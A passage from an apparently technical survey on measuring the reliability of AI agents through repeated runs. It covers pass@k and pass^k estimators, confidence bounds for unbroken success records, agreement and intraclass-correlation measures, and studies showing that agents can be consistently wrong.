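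When the tasks are fixed, some can be repeated more than others. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, kept all 42 of its tasks but repeated only those that had proved unreliable. This took fewer runs than running every task three times, and the overall score varied less. Finding the unreliable tasks had taken eight earlier rounds, so the method saves money only if a team reuses the same test many times.

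The most important limit is that the case for single runs applies only to estimating an average over a population of tasks. Someone who wants an agent to rename fields in a company's data models needs to know how often that edit succeeds, which they can't learn from running a thousand other tasks once each.

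## Repeated runs and the success rate of each edit

An evaluator has to run an edit repeatedly to learn how often an agent gets it right. If c of n runs succeed, c/n estimates the edit's success probability. Suppose an agent attempts the rename in the 40-line data model ten times and produces eight perfect files. The estimate is 80%, but a user may care more about whether three attempts would all succeed, or whether at least one of three would.

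### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

For a task with success probability p, the chance that all k runs succeed is pass^k = pᵏ, and the chance that at least one succeeds is pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Since nobody knows p, the usual estimators look at every group of k runs that one could pick from the n recorded ones:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, or 0 if b is larger than a. Ten runs contain 120 groups of three. With eight successes, 56 of those groups contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^3 is 56/120, or 0.467. Only two runs failed, so every group of three includes a success and the estimate of pass@3 is 1.

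Cubing the observed rate gives a higher figure, 0.8³ = 0.512. This is equivalent to drawing three runs with replacement, so it can count the same successful run two or three times. Milletarì and Kundu explain that overestimating the rate raises the result by more than an equally large underestimate lowers it. If the true success probability is 0.8, pass^3 is 0.512. Some sets of ten runs will have seven successes and others nine. Over many sets, the cubed rates average 0.549, while the group-counting estimates average 0.512.

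An estimator can be right on average and still be imprecise. In this example, the standard error of the group-counting estimate is 0.25 with ten runs and 0.17 with twenty, which is too large to judge a single task. Averaging the estimate over 100 such tasks, with ten runs each, reduces the standard error to 0.025. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, recommends 2k to 4k runs per task for a stable pass@k. The same advice applies to pass^k, because its error formula is the same with successes and failures swapped.

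Chen and colleagues introduced the pass@k estimator for code generation in 2021, and τ-bench added pass^k in 2024. A benchmark's score on either measure is the average of the values for its tasks. For the two hypothetical agents that each average 50%, the results are:

| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (always passes half the tasks) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Agent B (passes each task half the time) | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

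The order of the calculation matters because averaging first and then taking the fifth power would give 0.03 for both agents. If the average success probability is m, pass^k can range from mᵏ, when all tasks are equally hard, to m, when the agent always passes some tasks and never passes the rest. For k = 5, that range is 3% to 50% when m is 50%, but only 90% to 98% when m is 98%.

### What an unbroken record proves

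The standard error formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives 0 when an agent has passed every run, so it can't be used to measure the uncertainty in that result. It is more useful to find the lowest success probability that is still reasonably compatible with the record. An agent with success probability p passes n runs in a row with probability pⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% lower bound, 0.05^(1/n).

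| Unbroken record | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |
| 299 of 299 | 99% |

An agent that succeeds in five out of five runs may still fail almost half the time. Eight successes in ten runs are even weaker evidence of reliability, with a lower bound of 49% on the success rate.

The test also rejects many good agents. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time gets through 59 runs without a failure only 55% of the time. An evaluator can allow for one failure by planning 93 runs, which also establishes a success rate of at least 95% if no more than one run fails. But the evaluator has to choose the number of runs before starting. One who starts with 59 and extends the test to 93 after seeing a failure would approve an agent whose true success rate is exactly 95% about 7.5% of the time, instead of 5%.

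The bounds also assume that the evaluator chose the task in advance. If agent B attempts 100 tasks five times each, it will succeed on all five attempts for about three of them. Its success probability on those three is still 50%, so a report that described them as "solved reliably" would be wrong.

### Independent runs

All these formulas require that the outcome of one run doesn't influence another, so each run has to start from a fresh copy of the file. If the second run of the rename began with the file the first one left behind, `code` might already be `sku`. Notes that the agent keeps between runs would also link them, as would a cache that returns a stored response. If the cache replayed the first run nine times, an agent with a 50% success probability would score ten out of ten half the time.

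Thinkingbox-Bench, described in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), is a set of 507 tasks in which agents update business databases under company rules. Before each run, a program resets the database and opens a separate tool session. A second language model plays the customer or employee, and its wording changes between runs. The repeated runs therefore measure success over a range of conversations about the same request, which is closer to real use but makes it harder to tell how much of the variation in results comes from the agent.

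Repeating a task doesn't add tasks to the sample, even when the runs are independent. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Counting all 400 results as separate tasks gives an error of 2.5 points, which is wrong both for those 20 tasks alone, where the error is 2.0 points, and for a larger population of tasks, where it is 7.3 points. Even unlimited runs of the same 20 tasks would reduce the error for the larger population only to about 7.1 points.

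This mistake is easy to make in published work. *Change2Task* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt old coding tasks by removing the effect of past code changes from the current version of the same project, then tested whether agents did equally well on the original and rebuilt tasks. Four agents made three runs on each version of 200 tasks. The success rates differed by 0.08 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.25 to 1.42. The formula gives exactly that interval for 2,400 unrelated pairs of results, but each task contributed twelve of those pairs. If some rebuilt tasks are harder than their originals, the twelve results for each task tend to shift together, and the true interval is wider. The conclusion that the two versions are about equally hard on average probably still holds, but the estimate is less precise than the paper reports.

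### What happens to scores when every run must succeed

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated pass@5 and pass^5 from their ten runs on SWE-bench Verified. Li and colleagues ran each task 20 times. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Test | k | pass@1 | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 34.4 | 52.9 | 15.5 |
| Devstral-2 | SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 63.5 | 76.2 | 49.1 |
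| Qwen3.8-27B | Thinkingbox-Bench | 20 | 51.7 | 89.4 | 10.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | Thinkingbox-Bench | 20 | 57.4 | – | 17.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Thinkingbox-Bench | 20 | 66.5 | – | 47.5 |

The gap between pass@k and pass^k is the share of tasks on which k runs would give mixed results. With five runs, it is 37% for DeepSWE-preview and 27% for Devstral-2. With 20 runs, it is 78% for Qwen3.8-27B, so on most tasks the model could succeed but not reliably.

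Pass^k scores with different values of k aren't comparable, since pass^k can only fall as k grows. Similarly, in *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out that for agents that place clinical orders, the share of tasks on which something changes at least once can only rise with more runs, so a rate from five runs can't be compared with one from three.

Thinkingbox-Bench is the closest of these tests to editing structured files. Its checker compares the final database with the correct one and fails a run for any wrong, missing or extra change. Thirty tasks also have requirements for the agent's final message. Kimi-K3 trails Claude Opus 5 by 9 points on a single run but by 30 points when all 20 runs must succeed. The test settings may have lowered some models' scores, since most agents were limited to 4,096 tokens per reply and used medium reasoning.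 GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3% on a single run, below the older GPT-5.4 at 65.4%.

For the newest models, the best evidence comes from question answering rather than editing. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 elementary questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and three close variants of each. Each model answered every question six times, without tools. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers, the average fell to 86%.

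Most of that fall came from requiring success on all four variants. Repetition alone had little effect, since the chance of answering one question correctly four times in a row was still 94–98%. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, scored 93.8% on four repeats of a question and 80.5% on all four variants. If its failures on the variants had been unrelated, its expected score would have been 0.938⁴, or 77%. The actual score was close to that, so failing one variant was only weakly related to failing the others.

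These figures don't translate into a success rate for edits. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong at least once, so the set is harder than ordinary simple questions, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. On the original questions, 90.8% of people's individual answers were correct. Still, the result shows that current models can respond very consistently to one exact input and be noticeably less dependable across inputs that seem equivalent to a person.

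### Do more capable models become more reliable?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found that two years of large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, with five runs per task.

Much depends on what they call reliability. Their overall score combines consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and predictability, which here means how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Whether repeated runs have the same outcome makes up one ninth of the total. For that part, they compute

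outcome consistency = average of (2p̂ − 1)²,

where p̂ is the observed success rate on a task. A task that always passes scores 1, and so does a task that always fails. A task that passes half the time scores 0. They designed the measure this way to separate consistency from accuracy, but it has an odd consequence. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now passes nine times in ten drops from 1 to 0.64, although its pass^5 on that task has risen from 0 to 59%.

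With few runs, the measure also scores erratic agents too high. Agent B should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, so its expected score is 0.2.

Newer models can still give users more dependable work despite this finding, as the Thinkingbox-Bench results for at least one pair indicate. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 32.1% of single runs, and since pass^20 can't exceed pass@1, its pass^20 was at most 32.1%. Its successor, Claude Opus 5, passed 47.5% of tasks in all 20 runs.

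Rabanser and colleagues are still right that an accuracy score can't stand in for a reliability score, at least at the accuracies observed in their study and in Li and colleagues'. The two converge near 100%, because an agent that hardly ever fails can't be very inconsistent. How close to 100% an agent needs to be depends on the job. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the requirement should rise with an agent's autonomy, since an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be useful to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable when nobody does. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each edit would complete an unattended batch of 50 independent edits correctly 0.5% of the time. With a 99% chance on each edit, it would do so 61% of the time, and with a 99.9% chance, 95% of the time.

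### Comparing agents task by task

Repeated runs let an evaluator see which tasks account for the difference between two agents. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning in this way, using the 20 runs per task from Thinkingbox-Bench. Li and colleagues had trained the model on separate tasks, with the benchmark's strict verdict as the reward.

After training, pass@1 rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, with gains in all five business areas, including 4 points in retail and 15 in banking support. Pass@5 showed no statistically significant change and pass@20 hardly changed, but the estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 were higher. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes, and didn't greatly extend the range of tasks it could solve.

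That reading fits the data, with two qualifications. First, the model had already solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 runs before training, so pass@20 had little room to rise. Second, the trained model solved 19 of the 54 tasks that the untrained model had never solved. Part of this gain is luck, since 20 failures in a row are compatible with a success probability of up to 14%.

The average also hides losses. The observed success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Someone whose daily work resembles the 126 might be worse off with the better model. But most of the changes on individual tasks are too small to trust. An increase from 10 to 15 successes out of 20, for example, isn't significant. Milletarì and Kundu count 164 significant changes, compared with the 25 or so that chance alone would produce at the usual 5% error rate. Their approximate intervals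 are somewhat too narrow when success rates are near 0% or 100%. They count a change from 0 successes to 4 as significant, but an exact test gives a p-value of 0.11.

Tests that pool evidence over all tasks can detect smaller effects. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) used two such tests in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, which evaluated agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. On that benchmark, an agent running GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten.

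McNemar's test is applied here to whether an agent solved a task in every run, before and after a change in conditions. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes the change in the number of successful runs for each task, ranks the non-zero changes by size, and adds up the ranks of the increases. It therefore includes a task that went from one success in three runs to two, which McNemar's test leaves out.

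When the researchers rewrote the task instructions to make the success criteria explicit, both tests found a significant improvement with GPT-5, but only the Wilcoxon test did with Kimi 2.5. With GPT-5, 48 more tasks became fully reliable than stopped being so. With Kimi 2.5, the net gain was only 9 tasks, too few for McNemar's test to distinguish from chance, but the Wilcoxon test detected a small general rise, averaging 0.14 more successes per three runs. The rewriting drew on the benchmark's own evaluation scripts, so the gains partly reflect knowing how the tasks would be graded.

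The same tests showed that removing randomness from the model does not make an agent's results consistent. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and used arithmetic that doesn't depend on server load. The number of fully reliable tasks rose by 20 for OpenCUA and fell by 20 for a small Qwen model. OpenCUA succeeded in 25.9% of single runs, but all three runs succeeded in only 18.0% of sets of three. These figures would have been equal if nothing had varied between runs, so some variation must have come from outside the model, presumably from the desktop and its programs.

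### Retrying until a checker accepts

Occasional success can be enough if the user can recognise it. With a checker that never errs and up to k fresh attempts, the chance of getting a correct edit is pass@k. Five attempts would raise agent B's chance from 50% to 97% but wouldn't improve agent A's.

How much retries help therefore depends on whether an agent is more like A or B. Qwen3.8-27B is closer to B, and its success rate rises from 51.7% with one attempt to 89.4% with twenty. GPT-5.6 Sol was closer to A when Qi and colleagues tested it on 1,000 tasks made from the history of private software projects. It solved 11.0% of the tasks on an average run and 14.6% at least once in three runs.

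Real checkers make mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts every correct edit and a share f of the wrong ones. If the agent's success probability is p, the share of accepted edits that are wrong is

(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f).

If an agent succeeds 50% of the time, a checker that accepts every correct edit and 10% of wrong ones lets through 5 wrong edits for every 50 correct ones, so about 9% of the accepted edits are wrong. If the agent succeeds less often, the checker has to reject a larger share of the wrong edits to keep that figure at 9%.

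| Success probability | Wrong among accepted, if f = 10% | f needed to keep that share at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 47% | 0.11% |

For agent B, the share of accepted edits that are wrong stays at 9% however many attempts the user allows, because each attempt has the same odds. For agent A, the share rises with more attempts, because each further attempt at a task it can never do is another chance for a wrong edit to pass the checker. With one attempt per task, 9% of A's accepted edits are wrong. With up to five attempts it is 29%, and with no limit it approaches 50%. Capping the number of attempts therefore limits wrong edits as well as saving compute. These figures assume that wrong edits vary between attempts. If an agent makes the same undetected error every time, its edits will pass the checker every time.

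Benchmarks also tend to overstate what a user can gain from retries, because pass@k relies on the benchmark's hidden checker. For the rename, a user can easily automate the validity, dependency and preservation checks. The intent check requires a statement of what the user meant, which a vague request doesn't provide.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues told the agent when an attempt failed and let it try again, up to five times. GPT-5's success rate rose from 57.6% to 64.5%, well short of the 78% of tasks it solved at least once in ten separate runs. With retries it had fewer attempts, and an agent may also repeat the misunderstanding that caused the failure. When a simulated user explained what was wrong instead of only reporting failure, the rate reached 73.0%. Both kinds of feedback used the benchmark's evaluation results, which a real user wouldn't have.

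A retry also has to start from a clean state. With a file, the program can discard the failed version and copy the original again. A refund or an order is harder to undo once an agent has sent it, and Li and colleagues found that many failed runs made valid changes to the database and ended normally, with no sign during the run that anything had gone wrong.

### Dividing a budget between tasks and runs

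Adding new tasks usually gives a more precise average than repeating old ones, but only repeated runs of an edit help estimate that edit's own success rate. The table shows four ways to divide 600 runs between tasks and repeats, again assuming a between-task variance of 0.15 and a within-task variance of 0.10. The last column shows the most that a single task's runs could establish about its success rate if all of them succeeded.

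| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error of the average | Best 95% lower bound for one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 2.0 points | 5% |
| 120 | 5 | 3.8 points | 55% |
| 60 | 10 | 5.2 points | 74% |
| 10 | 60 | 12.3 points | 95% |

None of these plans works well both for estimating the average success rate and for showing whether a particular edit is reliable. Five runs on each of 120 tasks give a reasonable average and a first impression of how the failures are distributed, but five runs are too few to establish that any single edit is reliable.

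Many users, though, only need to know an agent's average success rate on a type of edit, rather than its success rate on each particular edit. A company that wants an agent to rename fields across its data models, for example, will probably request each rename only once. It can draw 59 renames at random from its own work and run each of them once. If all 59 succeed, the company can be 95% confident that the agent's average success rate on such renames is at least 95%. This takes as many runs as testing one rename 59 times, and it covers differences between files as well as differences between runs. But 59 successes don't rule out a kind of file on which the agent always fails, if that kind makes up less than 5% of the work.

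Repeated runs are the better choice when one edit recurs in the same form, such as a monthly change to the same ledger, or when a failure would be unusually harmful. They also rule out poor agents quickly. An evaluator who requires 59 successes in a row can stop at the first failure, which takes an average of five runs for an agent that succeeds 80% of the time.

In a mixed plan, the evaluator can run every task once and then use the remaining runs to repeat the edits that matter most. If the evaluator chooses those edits because they passed the first time, that pass shouldn't count towards their success rates, because an edit that failed would not have been chosen.

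## Agreement between runs and why it is not correctness

Run-to-run agreement is the similarity between repeated runs of the same task. Evaluators can measure most forms of it without a target file, specification or checker, so it appeals to users who have none of these, even though runs that agree can all be wrong.

### What to compare

An evaluator can compare the runs' verdicts, their edited files, the changes each run made or the tools each run called. Only comparing verdicts requires a checker. Comparing the agents' closing messages is of little use. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) recorded 1,140 runs of agents doing office tasks, and fewer than 5% of the closing messages matched exactly, even where the agents had called the same tools in the same order.

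Edited files need some preparation before they can be compared. In an invented example, three runs attempt the rename in the 40-line data model. Run 1 correctly changes `code` to `sku` in the definition and both references. Run 2 makes the same changes but saves the file with the type StockCount before OrderLine. Run 3 updates the definition and OrderLine's reference, but misses StockCount's reference and also renames the customers' `phone` field to `telephone`.

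Runs 1 and 3 match on 38 of 40 lines, while runs 1 and 2 differ wherever the swap moved a line. A line-by-line comparison therefore rates the defective file from run 3 as closer to run 1 than the equivalent file from run 2 is. To avoid this, the evaluator parses each file and sorts the parts whose order doesn't matter. Randomly generated identifiers also create false differences. If two runs add the same door to a building model, each door gets its own identifier, so the evaluator replaces the identifier with a label built from the door's type, position and wall.

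These rules can also hide real differences, such as a change in column order when another program reads the columns by position. The evaluator should therefore take the rules from the file format and set them before looking at the runs.

The next step is to list what each run changed, including the new values. Without the values, a run that renamed the field to `stock_id` would seem to agree with one that renamed it to `sku`.

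| Run | Definition | OrderLine reference | StockCount reference | Customers' `phone` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `sku` | `sku` | `sku` | – |
| 2 | `sku` | `sku` | `sku` | – |
| 3 | `sku` | `sku` | – | `telephone` |

For two runs with sets of changes A and B, the overlap (also called the Jaccard index) is

number of changes in both A and B / number of changes in A or B.

Runs 1 and 2 made the same three changes, so their overlap is 3/3, or 1. Run 3 shares two changes with each of the other runs, out of four different changes in each pair, so its overlap with each is 2/4, or 0.5. The average over the three pairs is 0.67.

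Three copies of run 3 would have an average overlap of 1, although every file would be wrong. Two runs that change nothing give 0/0, which evaluators usually count as full agreement. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports a similar pattern in three models that were asked to select the genes that met a statistical threshold. Repeated runs were nearly always identical, but some of these selections had little or no overlap with the correct set. Zero overlap with the correct set could mean that a model had picked only wrong genes or had returned an empty list every time.

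### How often two verdicts match

If an agent's success probability on a task is p, two independent runs both pass with probability p² and both fail with probability (1 − p)². They agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If an agent succeeds on 90% of runs, the probability that two independent runs agree is 0.81 (both succeed) + 0.01 (both fail), or 82%. If it succeeds on only 10%, the probability is 0.01 + 0.81, which is also 82%. An agent that nearly always succeeds and one that nearly always fails are therefore equally consistent by this measure. The outcome consistency score that Rabanser and colleagues use is twice this agreement minus 1, so both agents score 0.64.

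The evaluator estimates agreement as the share of pairs of recorded runs that have the same result. Eight passes and two failures form 45 pairs. Both runs pass in 28 of these and both fail in one, so the estimated agreement is 29/45, or 64%. Reporting the two kinds of match separately, as 62% and 2%, shows whether the runs agree mostly by passing or by failing, and it requires no extra runs.

Average agreement over a benchmark equals 1 minus twice the within-task variance. An agent that always passes the same half of its tasks and always fails the rest has 100% agreement, while one that passes each task half the time has 50%.

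### Correcting for chance

Runs can also agree because the agent passes almost everything. If the average success probability is m, two verdicts drawn from unrelated tasks agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². The usual correction rescales the observed agreement, with this chance level as the baseline:

corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

For pass-or-fail verdicts, this leads to a familiar quantity. The observed agreement is 1 − 2W, where W is the within-task variance, and the expected agreement is 1 − 2m(1 − m). Substituting both gives

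corrected agreement = 1 − W / (m(1 − m)),

which is the between-task share of the total variance, or the intraclass correlation. It is 1 for agent A and 0 for agent B.

The correction can give very different scores to good agents with the same overall success rate. Suppose an agent has a 98% chance of passing each task. Two of its runs on the same task agree 96% of the time, but so do two verdicts from different tasks, so its intraclass correlation is 0. An agent that always passes 98 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other two has an intraclass correlation of 1. Most users would hardly notice the difference between these agents. The formula divides by zero for an agent that fails every task.

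Several statistics make this kind of correction, and *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) sets out when each applies to human or automated raters. Cohen's kappa requires the same two raters throughout. Fleiss' kappa allows the raters to change as long as every item gets the same number of ratings, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings. Repeated runs are interchangeable, since the first run on one task has no particular connection to the first run on another. Fleiss' kappa therefore suits a complete set of verdicts, and Krippendorff's alpha suits one with gaps, for instance where some runs crashed before producing a file.

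None of these corrections makes agreement a measure of correctness. Caban points out that raters can agree perfectly about a distorted input. Similarly, runs that share a faulty checker can agree perfectly on a wrong edit.

### Intraclass correlations on GAIA and FRAMES

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues proposed reporting the intraclass correlation next to accuracy in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (December 2025). They ran models 64 times on each of the 165 questions in GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark with three levels of difficulty, and on each of 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests whether a model can combine facts from several documents. The table shows the results for GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search. The last column is calculated from the published variances.

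| Test | Model | Accuracy | Intraclass correlation | Two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 84% |
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 89% |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 88% |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 87% |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 91% |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 81% |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 87% |
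| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 82% |

On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o has the lowest intraclass correlation in the table and the highest raw agreement. Both figures are right because the model nearly always fails, so its runs nearly always match, but which few questions it gets right depends a lot on luck. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that single-run results on these questions are essentially unreliable. This is true of any individual success, but a single run would still correctly show that the model can't do these tasks.

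On FRAMES, GPT-5 is more accurate than GPT-4o but has a much lower intraclass correlation, which the paper takes as a sign of instability. GPT-5's runs do vary somewhat more, but its success rates also differ less from question to question. That second difference alone would have lowered its correlation to 0.58, even if its runs had varied no more than GPT-4o's.

Their advice to trust a gain in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation also rises is therefore too strict. Replacing agent A with one that succeeds 98% of the time on every task would lower the correlation from 1 to 0 but leave almost every user better off.

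The estimated correlation also depends on the number of runs. On the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate for GPT-4o fell from 0.428 with two runs per question to 0.304 with 64. One reason is that the researchers estimated the between-task variance from the spread of the observed success rates, which includes some luck. With n runs per task, luck adds W/n to that spread. For agent B, five runs per task would give an estimated correlation of about 0.17 instead of 0. Subtracting W/n from the spread removes this bias.

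Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks*, object that the intraclass correlation breaks down when agents score near the ceiling, as in the 98% example. They propose two replacements: the standard deviation of repeated scores on the same case, averaged over cases, and decision consistency, the share of cases on which every repetition gives the same verdict. Both avoid the problem because neither depends on how much the cases differ in difficulty. For the agent that succeeds 98% of the time on every task, five runs would all agree on about 90% of tasks.

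They tested these measures on graders instead of agents by having three evaluation programs score the same recorded runs repeatedly. Their results also show why consistency is a poor way to choose a grader. Agenta, which compares text by fixed rules, had a decision consistency of 100%. In a later test on 72 cases, it marked every case as a failure, although only 33 were. Strands Evals, whose judge model reads the full record of each run, had an average decision consistency of only 82%, but it caught 30 of the 33 failures and raised four false alarms.

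### Studies in which consistent agents did better

Yagubyan's study is the most direct evidence that agreement can predict success for agents that use tools. Six models attempted 19 tasks ten times each, using simulated tools such as email, calendars and contacts. One task was to find a message, look up its sender and schedule a meeting.

To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one list of tool names into the other, and divided by the length of the longer list:

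similarity = 1 − (number of steps changed / length of the longer list).

If one run opens a file, searches, edits and checks, and another does the same without searching, the similarity is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. The Jaccard index was again used to compare the arguments passed to the tools. Similarity averaged 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. Rabanser and colleagues found a related pattern, in which agents were much more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them.

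Yagubyan then split the combinations of model and task by their tool similarity. Where similarity was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Argument similarity didn't predict correctness.

Part of the link between similarity and correctness comes from the scoring. A run counted as correct only if it called every tool the task required, so a run that skipped one failed and was less similar to the runs that called it. The correlation was also modest (0.32). The paper reports almost the same two percentages for the top and bottom thirds as for the two halves, so at least one pair is probably wrong.

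The finding may not apply to file editing, where the tool call's arguments contain the edit. A correct rename and a blind text replacement can both be a single call to the same tool. In IfcGym, the only tool runs code, so two lists of tool names can differ only in length.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found a similar association in question answering, where the scoring didn't depend on the tools. Each of four models answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times; the questions require combining facts from several articles. On questions where a model took at most two distinct sequences of actions across its ten runs, it was right 82–87% of the time, depending on the model. Where it took four or more, it was right 41–65% of the time.

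Easy questions explain much of the link between consistency and correctness, because models tend to answer them both consistently and correctly. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link remained significant for three models and disappeared for the most accurate one, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It did not hold on the 36 hardest questions. Models behaved consistently on these questions in 61 cases, and 52 of the answers were scored as wrong. Around 30% of those 52 were correct answers in different words, which leaves roughly 36 consistent errors out of 61.

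### Studies in which consistent agents were wrong

*Confident and Wrong*, the paper with the already-fixed bugs, also reports a larger experiment with real bugs. Mehta had four models attempt 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified five times each. The table shows how often each model submitted a patch, how often the patch passed the tests, and on how many tasks the model submitted a patch all five times but never passed. The last two columns show the average similarity between a model's patches for the same task, where 1 means identical text.

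| Model | Submitted | Passed | Tasks always submitted, never passed | Similarity on those tasks | Similarity on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

GPT-5 submitted a patch on every run, but on 19 tasks none of its five patches worked. Someone who monitored only whether the agent finished would have counted every run as a success.

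One of the failures concerned Astropy, an astronomy library, which silently converted certain arrays to another type when a user added them to a table. The fix was to remove the four lines that did the conversion. In all five runs, Claude instead kept the conversion and added a warning about a future change, after 30 to 50 steps, and never passed. GPT-5 made the same mistake in about seven steps.

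Mehta overstates the similarity of such patches by calling them nearly identical. GPT-5's failed patches had a similarity of 0.27, compared with 0.01 for patches from different tasks, which is a weak baseline because two patches for the same bug usually touch the same code. The last column offers a more useful comparison. If both columns use the same text measure, GPT-5's patches were about as similar on the tasks it always failed as on all its tasks, so a user couldn't have told the failures from the successes by similarity alone.

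Five failures in a row are also compatible with a success probability of up to 45%, so GPT-5 may be able to pass some of the 19 tasks. But the misreadings were hard to correct. Asking GPT-5 to explain its understanding of the bug before editing raised its pass rate only from 44.4% to 46.0%. Asking it to write a failing test first gave a pass rate of 44.0%, though the number of tasks where it always submitted an edit but never passed fell from 19 to 16.

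An evaluation can look stable when every run fails, even if the failures have nothing in common. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (September 2026), Xu, Yang and colleagues studied how agents recover after going wrong partway through a task. They froze 12 failed runs and tried three ways of continuing each one: retrying, verifying the work so far, or handing over to a new agent. They repeated this in separate batches and checked whether the same option came out best in each batch.

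With one attempt per option, batches run with GPT-5.6 Luna agreed on the best option 85.4% of the time, but the options they picked succeeded in only 1.4% of fresh attempts. Whenever the batches agreed, all three options had failed in both, so they tied for best at zero. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often (8.3%), and its batches agreed less often (73.4%) because each success broke a tie. More than half of the 864 attempts failed because the model didn't follow the test's protocol, so the success rates are a poor guide to how well these models recover, but the ties would mislead an evaluator whatever caused the failures.

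Xu and colleagues also prove that more repetitions wouldn't solve the problem if the evaluator records only which option wins. Suppose two options succeed 90% and 80% of the time. If every success becomes a failure, every failure becomes a success, and the two options are swapped, their success rates become 20% and 10%. The first option's lead over the second is still the same after every round, so the record of winners is identical in both cases. The overall success rate would distinguish them, and an evaluator who has run the attempts already has it.

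### When matching runs are evidence

These results fit together once one asks how often two wrong runs match each other. Let p be the probability that a run produces the correct file, and assume that there is only one. Let q be the probability that two wrong runs produce the same wrong file. Two runs then match with probability p² + (1 − p)²q, and the share of matches that are correct is

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²q).

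| Success probability | Wrong runs match 1% of the time | 50% of the time | Always |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.9% | 97% | 94% |
| 50% | 99% | 67% | 50% |
| 20% | 86% | 11% | 6% |

Let p be the probability that a run is correct and q the probability that two wrong runs match. A file that two runs agree on is more likely to be correct than a file from a single run only if q is less than p/(1 − p). This is always true for an agent that is right more than half the time. For an agent that is right 20% of the time, two wrong runs have to match less than 25% of the time. If they match more often than that, the file the two runs agree on is less likely to be correct than a file from a single run.

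Verdicts are the extreme case. Any two failures match, so q is 1 and agents that fail everywhere look stable. In Mehta's question-answering study, the models were right 72–82% of the time, so agreement was bound to help on average. It didn't help on the hardest questions, where the models were usually wrong and often wrong in the same way.

The number of possible wrong answers also affects q. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from models in the GPT-4.1 family. Agreement correlated with correctness at 0.20 to 0.38 on science questions with four options, and at 0.31 to 0.59 on mathematics problems whose answers range from 0 to 999. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model on the science questions. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, but the shared answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

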